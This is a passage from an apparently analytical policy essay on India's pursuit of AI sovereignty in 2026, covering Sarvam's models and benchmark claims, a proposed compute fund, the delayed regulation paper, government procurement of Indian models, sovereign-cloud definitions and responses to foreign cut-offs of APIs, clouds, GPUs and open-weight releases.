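Sarvam's case is strongest on Indian languages. The company wrote 110 prompts in English, translated them into 22 languages and put each translation in both its native script and Latin letters, which many Indians use in text messages, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers, using reference answers from Claude Opus 4, and chose the larger Sarvam model's answer 90% of the time.

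A 90% win rate means the judge usually preferred Sarvam's answer, not that the answer was much better or even correct. The prompts are also translations, so they may not reflect what a farmer in Odisha would ask. But Sarvam published the prompts, so anyone can repeat the test with a different judge or with Indian speakers.

On 22 November Sarvam released an improved version, Sarvam-105B-1711. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that its average on eight tests of conversational tasks rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and its score on Indian languages from 30.1 to 79.1. These results come from Sarvam's internal tests. A user on X put Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, at 74.0 on the same eight tests and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 66.3. Still, a jump of that size in nine months suggests that Sarvam's team is learning quickly.

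The hardware requirement may be the most encouraging part of the release for domestic control. A compressed version of 65 gigabytes runs on a single Nvidia workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. A district hospital could run the model on its own premises, without renting computing power from a cloud company, and continue summarising patients' notes in Tamil during a cut-off.

Sarvam also sells access to other companies' models. Its Token Factory service hosts several open-weight models, some of them Chinese, on GPUs that Kumar said Sarvam had obtained without state support. Critics accused the company of abandoning its purpose of building Indian models. Kumar replied that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country, and that hosting other companies' models didn't conflict with training its own. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, was also more hopeful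 about India's position than most commentators.

The critics have a point about how Sarvam's engineers spend their time. But a company that lost access to an American API tomorrow would probably get more help from a strong Chinese model running on Indian servers than from a weaker Indian model. Hosting Chinese models gives India a fallback now, and the income may help pay for training.

### Do Indian models reach 80% of the frontier?

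In November an unnamed official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official apparently did not name the Indian models, the test or the frontier models used for comparison. The 60–70% figure that the IT ministry gave in July for its fallback testing has the same problem.

Sarvam's results depend heavily on the choice of test. The table shows the original 105-billion-parameter model's score divided by that of a leading American model.

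| Test | Sarvam 105B | American model | Sarvam's score as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 81.7 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 83.7 | 98% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 71.7 | o4-mini, 80.2 | 89% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 45.0 | o4-mini, 68.1 | 66% |
| Intelligence Index (several benchmarks) | 18 | Claude Fable 5, 64.9 | 28% |

The first three rows, which come from Sarvam, average about 84%, so tests like these could easily support a figure of 80%. But Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini date from spring 2025 and were about a year and a half old when the official spoke. Only the last row uses a model that was at the frontier in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) published Fable 5's score in June, two months after Sarvam's, and small changes to the index in between could shift the 28% a little.

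On that index, 80% of Fable 5's score would be about 52. An Indian model with that score would roughly match GPT-5.2, which led with 51 when Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. By July, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had passed the 80% mark. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57, or 93% of the 61 it gave the leader, Claude Opus 5.

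The November version of Sarvam's model would surely score above 18, but it came out two weeks after the official spoke. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* shows no score for the company on the current index, which includes long office assignments, changes to open-source software, scientific work and hard physics problems. A figure based on exams and conversation would leave out all of these, as well as the ability to find security flaws, which India most wanted from Mythos.

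The official may have been thinking of a narrower model. An Indian speech model could well reach 80% of the best foreign model's performance in Hindi or Marathi, and might beat it.

Even a model that really is 80% as good as a frontier model could be too weak for some jobs. If the frontier model reads 95 of every 100 insurance forms correctly, the weaker one would get 76 right. The insurer's staff would have 24 misread forms to find instead of five, and might decide it was quicker to read all the forms themselves.

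### A ₹20,000 crore fund

The autumn's first policy proposal was a ₹20,000 crore ($2.15 billion) National Frontier AI and Compute Fund, on which the government was consulting in September. By the end of the month K.B.S. Sidhu, a retired senior civil servant from Punjab, was asking for his state's share, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran. He wanted AI for farming and water management, and models in Punjabi. The Cabinet does not appear to have approved the fund by early December.

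The sum is almost twice the Mission's five-year outlay. Inc42's *Govt To Double IndiaAI Mission’s Outlay To INR 20,000 Cr* reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then junior IT minister, had promised to double the Mission to the same ₹20,000 crore, but the outlay has not changed since. The new fund would be separate from the research and innovation scheme in the February Budget, which is also ₹20,000 crore.

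Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts American spending at about fifty times India's, roughly the ratio Waslekar and colleagues had estimated, and the whole fund would close only 0.3% of the gap. But at the Mission's March price, the fund could pay for 1.3 billion H100-hours, enough to repeat the training run for Sarvam's larger model about 2,500 times. India could use that computing time for something far more ambitious if it had the teams and the data.

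Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argued that the government should spend on data instead of computing power. Computing power gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, and Sahdev expects a GPU to be close to scrap after about eight years. On this view, a compute subsidy makes India faster for a few years, while the country's real advantage is the number of languages its people speak.

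That argument is persuasive about ordinary economic growth, and Sarvam's reliance on synthetic text supports it. It is less persuasive about a cut-off, because falling world prices don't help a country that can't get an export licence. GPUs already installed in India would keep working, so it makes sense for a fund meant to protect against foreign restrictions to buy some chips early. But since Indian users aren't fully using the GPUs the Mission already has, most of the next ₹20,000 crore would probably do more good spent on data, researchers' salaries and testing.

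### The delayed consultation paper

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. According to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), it would cover safety, skills and ways to limit harm, and industry would have to do much of the regulating itself. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) adds that Vaishnaw was especially worried about deepfakes, which are fake but realistic images, video or sound.

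India has no general law on AI and mostly relies on its Information Technology Act of 2000. In June the ministry's Secretary, S. Krishnan, said it was not yet time to regulate. By 23 October Vaishnaw thought the risks called for a law, and he again promised the paper in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The deadline for the consultation paper passed on 7 November. A month later the paper had still not appeared, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). That explanation is understandable given how quickly frontier models advanced this year, but it will apply equally next month.

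The delay matters to domestic control because, if the government wants departments to adopt Indian models, somebody has to decide what tests a model must pass before it handles tax records or helps a doctor. Without common rules, each department would have to set its own standard or trust the seller. Vaishnaw's description does not suggest that the paper would deal with foreign cut-offs.

### Should the government buy Indian?

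The procurement plan surfaced on 9 November, when Business Standard reported that, according to senior officials, the government was likely to push for Indian models in critical sectors that it owns and runs, such as defence and aerospace. One official said this could include asking critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. Defence bodies were already building language models on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks, and the government had asked them to look at using the Mission's models there. The officials did not say that the government had made a decision, and it had not published an order by early December.

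Vaishnaw had announced a related rule in October that only companies on a government-approved list could bid for AI projects in central and state departments. He presented the list as a safety measure, not a preference for Indian suppliers, but officials could use it to favour them by leaving foreign companies off. The government was also acquiring 3,000 GPUs for its own use, which would give departments somewhere to run the models.

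State buying would give Indian developers steady demand. Twelve developers are building models with public help, and several will need large customers once the subsidies end. A five-year contract with a ministry lets a company hire engineers and plan its next model. The company also hears every day from clerks about what the model gets wrong, feedback that a benchmark can't provide.

The security argument is strongest for the armed forces. A model on an air-gapped machine in a naval base doesn't send plans to a foreign server, and no foreign official can switch it off. Most of that protection comes from where the model runs, so a downloaded American or Chinese model would have it too. With an Indian model, the navy can also sue the developer in an Indian court and question it about the training data, and a foreign government is less likely to have planted a hidden flaw. These are good reasons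 to accept a somewhat weaker model for weapons and intelligence work.

For other critical work, the weaker model could itself be a security risk. CERT-In's access to Mythos became public only six days before the plan surfaced. A complete ban on foreign frontier models would end that access unless officials made an exception, and it would not bind attackers. Aerospace is also an odd choice, since aircraft design involves physics and engineering software, and Sarvam has published little evidence that its models can help with either.

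Protected sales might also make the models worse. Only about half of the Mission's developers had released anything, and far fewer offered a general-purpose text model that a ministry could use for everyday work. Sarvam faced fierce competition in the open market. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes that market as already crowded with global companies. In November, Sarvam cut its blended price by about two-thirds, from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens, while comparing its model with American rivals. A supplier has little reason to cut prices or compare its model with rivals if it knows the ministry can't buy elsewhere.

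A better rule would restrict how departments get a model but allow models from any country, except in the most secret work. It could require a department to hold the model's weights itself, or to keep a tested fallback whose weights it holds, and then let it choose whichever model did best on its own documents. Sarvam might win a contract to sort petitions in Odia or Kannada, but it would probably lose one to check a payments system's code, and the department would be safer with the better model. Sarvam already sells to customers who want to hold a model themselves. Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time* describes a model that companies can adapt and run on their own machines.

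Vaishnaw's broader ambition may conflict with the procurement plan. On 6 November he said that India was focusing on becoming "the application capital of the world", according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. He wanted Indian companies to turn advances in AI models into useful services, above all in farming, healthcare and education. This goal resembles NITI Aayog's 2018 proposal and Nandan Nilekani's advice, and it is realistic for a country with so many software developers.

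Developers who want to sell applications worldwide will usually choose the best model they can afford, and in late 2026 that was rarely an Indian one. Many would rely on American APIs. The government can limit that dependence in the services it pays for by refusing to buy an application until the supplier has shown it working on a model that runs in India.

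## How much control India needs: the argument from August to December 2026

Officials have to decide what counts as sovereign AI before they can favour it, and in early December 2026 the government still had no official definition. IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026) reports that an analysis of 55 central-government documents found no definition of AI sovereignty, no criteria for assessing it and no roadmap for reaching it. IANS does not name the analysts, but earlier criticism was similar. *Towards AI sovereignty* (2025), a journal article, credited India with ambition and some good policies but found no overall strategy, and noted that policy often changed when ministers reacted to political irritations.

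Consultancies have offered their own definitions, which would cost very different amounts to meet. EY's *Agentic AI report 2026* includes control over semiconductor manufacturing, which India is unlikely to have for AI chips before the 2030s. KPMG's *Sovereign AI and national security* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which India builds on domestic foundations but stays connected to global technology. India could meet this definition much sooner, and may already meet it on a generous reading.

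### What makes a cloud provider sovereign?

The missing definition already matters for government contracts. In March 2026 MeitY issued a memorandum on how public bodies should choose cloud services. According to Vision IAS's *Desi data to get top secret & A-B sovereign cover* (2026), which summarizes a newspaper report, the memorandum keeps top secret and secret data off the cloud and sorts other sensitive data into two categories, A and B. telecomlive's *Sovereign cloud gains ground* reports that the ministry's guidance lets departments use "sovereign cloud providers" for tax systems, land records, Aadhaar and UPI, India's instant payment system. But the memorandum does not specify what makes a provider sovereign.

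Suppose a state wants a sovereign provider for its land records, and Google bids. Google's Indian cloud subsidiary is registered in India and could keep the records in a data centre there, so it would pass a test based on registration or location. It would fail a test based on ownership because its parent is American. Yotta would pass all three tests, but every bidder would fail a test that required Indian-made GPUs.

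A more useful test would be who can suspend the state's account, since a foreign government would probably use that power. Tata Communications' *Digital Atmanirbharta* argues that storing data in India means little without control of the "control plane", the software that manages a cloud's machines and accounts. The point is correct, though Tata sells cloud services that would do well on this test.

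The government's later moves left the question open. In April it was considering making energy, telecom and banking companies use Indian clouds, according to Vision IAS's *Centre keen firms in critical sectors use 'Made in India' cloud systems* (2026). By September it was consulting Google, Amazon and Apple about a sovereign cloud for its own data, according to Cobrapost's *India Works On "Sovereign Cloud", Consults Tech Giants Amazon, Google, Apple* (2026), citing NDTV. In October the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam reported in *ഡാറ്റാ പ്രൊട്ടക്ഷൻ ആക്ട്* (2026) that the government had decided to move its data off foreign clouds and fully under Indian control. Two weeks later, an official factsheet still listed Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle among 30 approved cloud providers, according to IANS's *India's cloud data capacity projected to grow nearly 4-5 times by 2030* (2026).

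These reports could all be true if the government means to exclude foreign clouds only from its most sensitive work, or to let an Indian operator run American software and hold the passwords. Until MeitY publishes a test for what counts as a sovereign cloud, a company deciding whether to build one has to guess whether it would qualify.

### How much control is enough?

Some companies want Indian control of every layer. In a press release carried by the Milwaukee Sun (*ESDS Software Solution Launches Swaraj Cloud*), Piyush Somani, who heads the Indian cloud company ESDS, called for India to develop and govern its own data, cloud, AI, compute and cybersecurity. The argument is that anyone abroad who controls one layer could stop the others. Writing about Mythos, the Mumbai think tank Gateway House similarly argues that if a foreign company holds a "master key" to software flaws, the safety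 of Indian banks and power grids depends on that company's goodwill.

But no country has achieved self-sufficiency in every layer. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared China with the G7 countries and their partners across eight layers. It found that China dominated critical raw materials and connected devices and led in energy, while the G7 group dominated chips, cloud services and applications. The two were level on AI models. India would be trying to do alone, and with far less money, what neither side has managed. Brookings (2026) also concluded that no country can separate itself entirely from the research, supply chains and data that AI depends on.

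Controlling only sensitive systems would cost much less. The March memorandum takes roughly this approach, which lets the government put scarce engineers where a failure would do most harm. But it is hard to decide which systems are sensitive. A list of government databases would include land records but leave out a private hospital's scans, although losing the scans for a day could do much more harm than losing the land records. Companies that sell sovereign clouds also have a reason to want a long list. Airtel, a telecoms company that sells cloud services, has pushed for sovereign clouds to give India control over Indians' data, according to Business Standard's *Airtel seeks sovereign stack to control Indians' data processed overseas* (2026).

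Others accept foreign technology but want to be able to stop using it. This was the main theme of a Delhi roundtable held by the Chintan Research Foundation, a think tank, and the law firm Ikigai Law, IANS reported on 2 December. Participants asked what India should build itself and what it could safely buy from trusted partners at each layer: chips, compute, cloud, data, models and applications. They also asked where a small or specialised model would be enough, so that India would not pay for frontier ability it did not need.

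The organisers' statement describes sovereignty as a spectrum and says real control could come from audit rights, portability, installation on the customer's premises and the ability to change provider. It warns that rules based on nationality or location can raise costs and weaken competition. The organisers would judge a system by whether India can operate, audit, maintain and replace it, which is close to the meaning of domestic control used here. They plan to turn the discussion into a report for the IT ministry.

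Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* likewise treats sovereignty as the ability to act independently, which a country can have without making everything itself. The weakness of this position is that contracts do not override export orders. Even if Anthropic had promised an Indian bank audit rights, it would still have disabled Fable 5 in June.

Nirupama Rao, a former Foreign Secretary, put more weight on influence. In an August opinion piece, she called for "strategic agency", which she defined partly as the ability to "make choices that others must take seriously" (IANS, *India must build 'strategic agency' in AI, not just autonomy*, 2026). She considered full autonomy an illusion but thought it equally mistaken to believe that access to world markets made Indian capability unnecessary. She suggested France, Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries as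 research and manufacturing partners, Singapore for its regulatory expertise, and the Gulf states for capital and energy.

Rhodium Group is more specific about India's bargaining power. The US wants businesses around the world to adopt American AI before China can sell them a complete alternative, and Indian IT companies already install such systems for clients in many countries. Rhodium expects Delhi to ask in return for reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a role in allied manufacturing. But the bargain could deepen India's dependence. ORF America's *How the United States and India Can Overcome the Sovereign Compute Trap* points out that American efforts to export chips, cloud services and cables as a package conflict directly with India's wish for its own infrastructure.

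Bargaining is also slow, and a government bargains badly if its hospitals stop working on the first day of a dispute. A tested fallback would therefore make Rao's approach more credible, because hospitals could keep running while Delhi negotiated.

In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, the policy researcher Urvashi Aneja (2026) argued that India should measure whether AI is useful before worrying about who built it. Officials count users, sectors and languages, she wrote, but those figures don't show whether a system works or whom it harms. She accepted that most of India's specialised models are built on a few American companies' technology, and thought dependence became a problem when India could not negotiate its terms. She proposed independent evaluation, enforced through government purchasing. A supplier would have to show that its system works in Indian languages, give evidence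 that it is safe in the setting where people would use it, and accept later monitoring if the stakes were high.

Evaluating models well is difficult. Aneja cites a review of 445 tests for language models, in which only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models. Many Indian languages have no test data, and questions translated from English miss how people speak. Evaluation also can't make a foreign company keep supplying a model. But it would have tested the unnamed official's claim that Indian models reach 80% of the frontier, and a department needs that kind of evidence to choose a fallback sensibly.

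These positions overlap, and most of their supporters would accept some of the others' measures. They differ more clearly when applied to particular cut-offs.

### A foreign API is disabled

An application that can call only the disabled models stops working the same day. Many Indian companies could be exposed. Kapoor and Saad cite a Competition Commission of India study in which 67% of the AI firms surveyed worked only on applications, which suggests that most firms have no model of their own to fall back on. Some of those firms use open-weight models and would be unaffected.

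If the order covered only one American company, other providers' APIs would keep working, and a prepared customer could switch to another American provider in a few hours. Any downloaded model would also keep working as long as its owner had machines to run it. If the order covered all American providers, customers would need a model those providers could not cut off, ideally running on Indian-owned machines. A team that had never tested such a model might need weeks to find GPUs, rewrite its prompts and check the results.

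Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026) reports that companies in regulated industries increasingly care where a model processes their data, as well as where they store it. But local processing would not keep the model available, and the same is true of Claude on Amazon's servers in India.

On the day of a withdrawal order, a ministry running a foreign model on machines it controls, with no outside connection, would be better off than one using an Indian model hosted on an American cloud. In December 2025 a Google representative told Mint that the company could supply its Gemini models inside a secluded cloud. If a ministry ran Gemini on disconnected machines, Google couldn't turn it off remotely. The ministry would get no more updates after the order, and continuing to use the model might break the contract. It would also need to check beforehand that the software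 would not stop when a licence expired.

This partly answers one of the roundtable's questions, whether a foreign-provided service can ever be sovereign. Such a service can protect India from a sudden cut-off almost as well as a sovereign one, but it can't let India inspect the model, change it or build its successor.

Managed dependence therefore works well in this case, provided at least one alternative is outside the reach of an American order. Indian chips would make no difference. Bargaining might shorten the cut-off but would not keep anyone working while it lasted.

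### A foreign-owned cloud suspends an Indian customer

India has already experienced a small version of this. In 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. *Govt keen firms in critical sectors use Made in India cloud systems* reports that the incident prompted the government's discussions about requiring Indian clouds, and that Microsoft blamed an automated compliance system. Because the sanctions were European, good relations between Delhi and Washington would not have been enough to prevent the suspension.

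A cloud suspension does more damage than the loss of a model. A company that keeps everything in one cloud loses its databases, website, internal programs and backups on the same day, along with any Indian AI model it runs there. Services that a company runs on its own machines or with other providers keep working, perhaps for years, unless they depend on something in the suspended account, such as a login system.

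The company also needs a current copy of its data elsewhere before it learns of any order. A bank with one petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would need a little over nine days to move it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, even if nothing went wrong.

BHASHINI, the government's translation service for Indian languages, shows what preparation involves. According to an announcement published by Digital India, the government's digital programme, BHASHINI now runs entirely on Indian cloud and GPU infrastructure supplied by Yotta. An Indian owner protects customers from foreign orders, but Yotta could still raise its prices or go out of business. BHASHINI should be able to move again if that happens, because the new system uses open-source parts that work on different clouds, according to CRN Asia's *Yotta enables BHASHINI's migration to sovereign AI cloud on Indian infrastructure*.

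The March memorandum would not have protected Nayara, because it covers government work. The requirement officials discussed in April might have, since it would apply to energy companies. But the same officials admitted that Indian clouds are less mature than their foreign competitors and can't expand as easily. If a bank moved everything to a less reliable cloud to avoid a suspension that may never come, it might suffer more outages overall.

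A better rule would let the bank keep its daily work on whichever cloud is best but require it to keep a working copy of its essential services with an Indian-owned provider. The bank would have to pay for storage twice and practise switching to the copy, but this would cost much less than moving everything. The rule would also give Indian cloud companies steady business while they improve.

### India can't buy new GPUs

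If the US refused to license any more GPUs for India, nothing would stop that day. The damage would build up over years.

If 5% of the public pool's 38,000 GPUs failed each year and India could not replace them, about 29,400 would be left after five years. Losses could be higher if the order also covered spare parts and repairs. Indian developers could still train new models for a while on chips already in the country. A trillion-parameter model like the one Sarvam is planning might need 6.25 million H100-hours for its main training run, which is about nine weeks on 4,000 H100s. But Indian developers would fall behind foreign competitors who bought several newer generations of chips.

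A milder version nearly happened under the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which would have limited India to about 50,000 of the most advanced GPUs, according to *India AI infrastructure* by the blogger m2kulkarni. Yotta alone now plans to order 95,000. Such a limit would have left plenty of chips for essential public services but ended much of the private building boom.

GPU supplies could also stop without an American order. Digital India's official statement *Government has strengthened the legal framework pertaining to network security* acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", presumably Taiwan. A blockade or earthquake there would cut off India and almost everyone else, whatever the US had promised.

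India can take only modest measures soon. Takshashila Institution (2026), in a paper on Nvidia's sales to China, recommends seeking reliable access through Pax Silica and paying for open-source software that lets programs run on different makers' GPUs. Such software would reduce reliance on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and help if Nvidia could not supply enough GPUs. It would help less against a US government restriction, because AMD and Intel are also American. India would find it very hard to accept Huawei, the obvious alternative, after restricting Chinese technology companies.

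MeitY's new purchasing rules may help in the longer term. Business Standard's *MeitY revises local content norms for 6 key IT hardware product categories* (2026) reports that they give more credit for research, product design and intellectual property in India. They also reward local chip manufacturing, according to Hindustan Times' *Meity revises 'Made in India' rules for govt IT hardware purchases* (2026). But an AI server designed in Bengaluru would still need imported GPUs. Gateway House counts Indian designs for 2-nanometre chips among the country's protections, although India has no factory that can make them.

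Only this case supports self-sufficiency down to the chip, and only if the refusal lasts until Indian chips are available. If it lasts two or three years, a stock of spare GPUs would help more, and India already has some GPUs sitting idle.

### Foreign developers stop releasing open-weight models

Downloaded models would keep working, so nothing would fail on the first day here either. How soon users would need better models depends on the work. A model that summarises patients' notes might remain useful for five years, especially if the software gave it current medical guidelines to read. A model that looks for flaws in a bank's code would become inadequate much sooner, because attackers would be using newer models.

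AI has been improving so quickly that even a short stop in releases would matter at the frontier. The leading score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 51 around the start of the year to about 65 in June, although changes to the index may explain a little of the rise. If releases had stopped in January, Indian users would have been well behind by the summer, even with the best downloaded model.

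Open-weight releases are unlikely to all stop at once. Chinese and American companies both publish weights, for competing reasons, and a restriction by one government would not bind the other country's companies. Takshashila's paper therefore recommends keeping American, Chinese and Indian models in use. It considers Chinese open models safe to rely on in one respect, since they don't require Chinese hardware. The more plausible danger may be that a developer losing money keeps its best model behind an API.

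Indian models matter most if foreign developers stop publishing theirs, because only a developer that is still training models could replace them. Rhodium reports that India's efforts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls" and that Chinese models are an attractive starting point. Building on one would give India a better model next year, but the Indian team would skip the earliest and most expensive stage of training, and it would need that experience if no new foreign models appeared. Some public money should therefore go to training from scratch, even when the result is worse than a model India could download for free.

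The columnist Srinivasan wanted India to have at least two credible models of its own by 2030 (*Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, 2026). Two is a sensible minimum, since a single developer could fail or raise its prices. Srinivasan also thought India should own enough of each layer that no single decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley could switch off a hospital, a court system or an advice service for farmers.

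### What each kind of protection costs

| Measure | Foreign API disabled | Foreign-owned cloud suspended | New GPUs refused | Open-weight releases stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-owned data centres in India | No help | No help | Only if the owner keeps serving Indians | No help | Tax forgone until 2047, plus land and power |
| Indian-owned data centres | Helps if a suitable model is installed | Helps if data and software are already there | Helps for several years | Keeps old models running | Less mature cloud services |
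| Indian models whose weights the user holds | Helps with tasks they do well | Helps if they run elsewhere | Lets users keep working, but gives no new chips | Helps most | Weaker performance on difficult work |
| Indian-made AI chips | No help | No help | Helps, probably not before the mid-2030s | No help | Very large public investment and slower chips at first |

The burdens of buying chips and of using a weak model are hard to compare because they fall on different people. The government would pay for most of the chips, while users would have to deal with a weak model's mistakes and spend more time checking its work. A programmer forced to replace Fable 5 with Sarvam's model would lose a great deal, but a clerk sorting letters in Marathi might not notice any loss, and Sarvam's model would be far cheaper.

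Replacing a mature foreign service can be affordable where a good Indian product exists. The government spent ₹180.10 crore ($19.4 million) moving 16.68 lakh official email accounts to Zoho, according to LatestLY's *Rs 180.10 crore spent on migrating 16.68 lakh govt email accounts*. At the contract's prices of ₹170 to ₹300 per account a month, a year of service for all of them would cost roughly ₹340 crore to ₹600 crore ($37 million to $65 million). The extra cost of control is smaller than that, because a foreign supplier would also have charged for the service.

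Reserving 800 H100s for essential services would cost about ₹107 crore a year, before engineers' pay and testing. That is less than a third of what India may pay for official email. Srinivasan set a 2030 deadline for critical services to have tested fallbacks. That deadline is reasonable for Indian models but much too late for fallbacks, because a department could install an existing open-weight model on GPUs already in India and test it within months.
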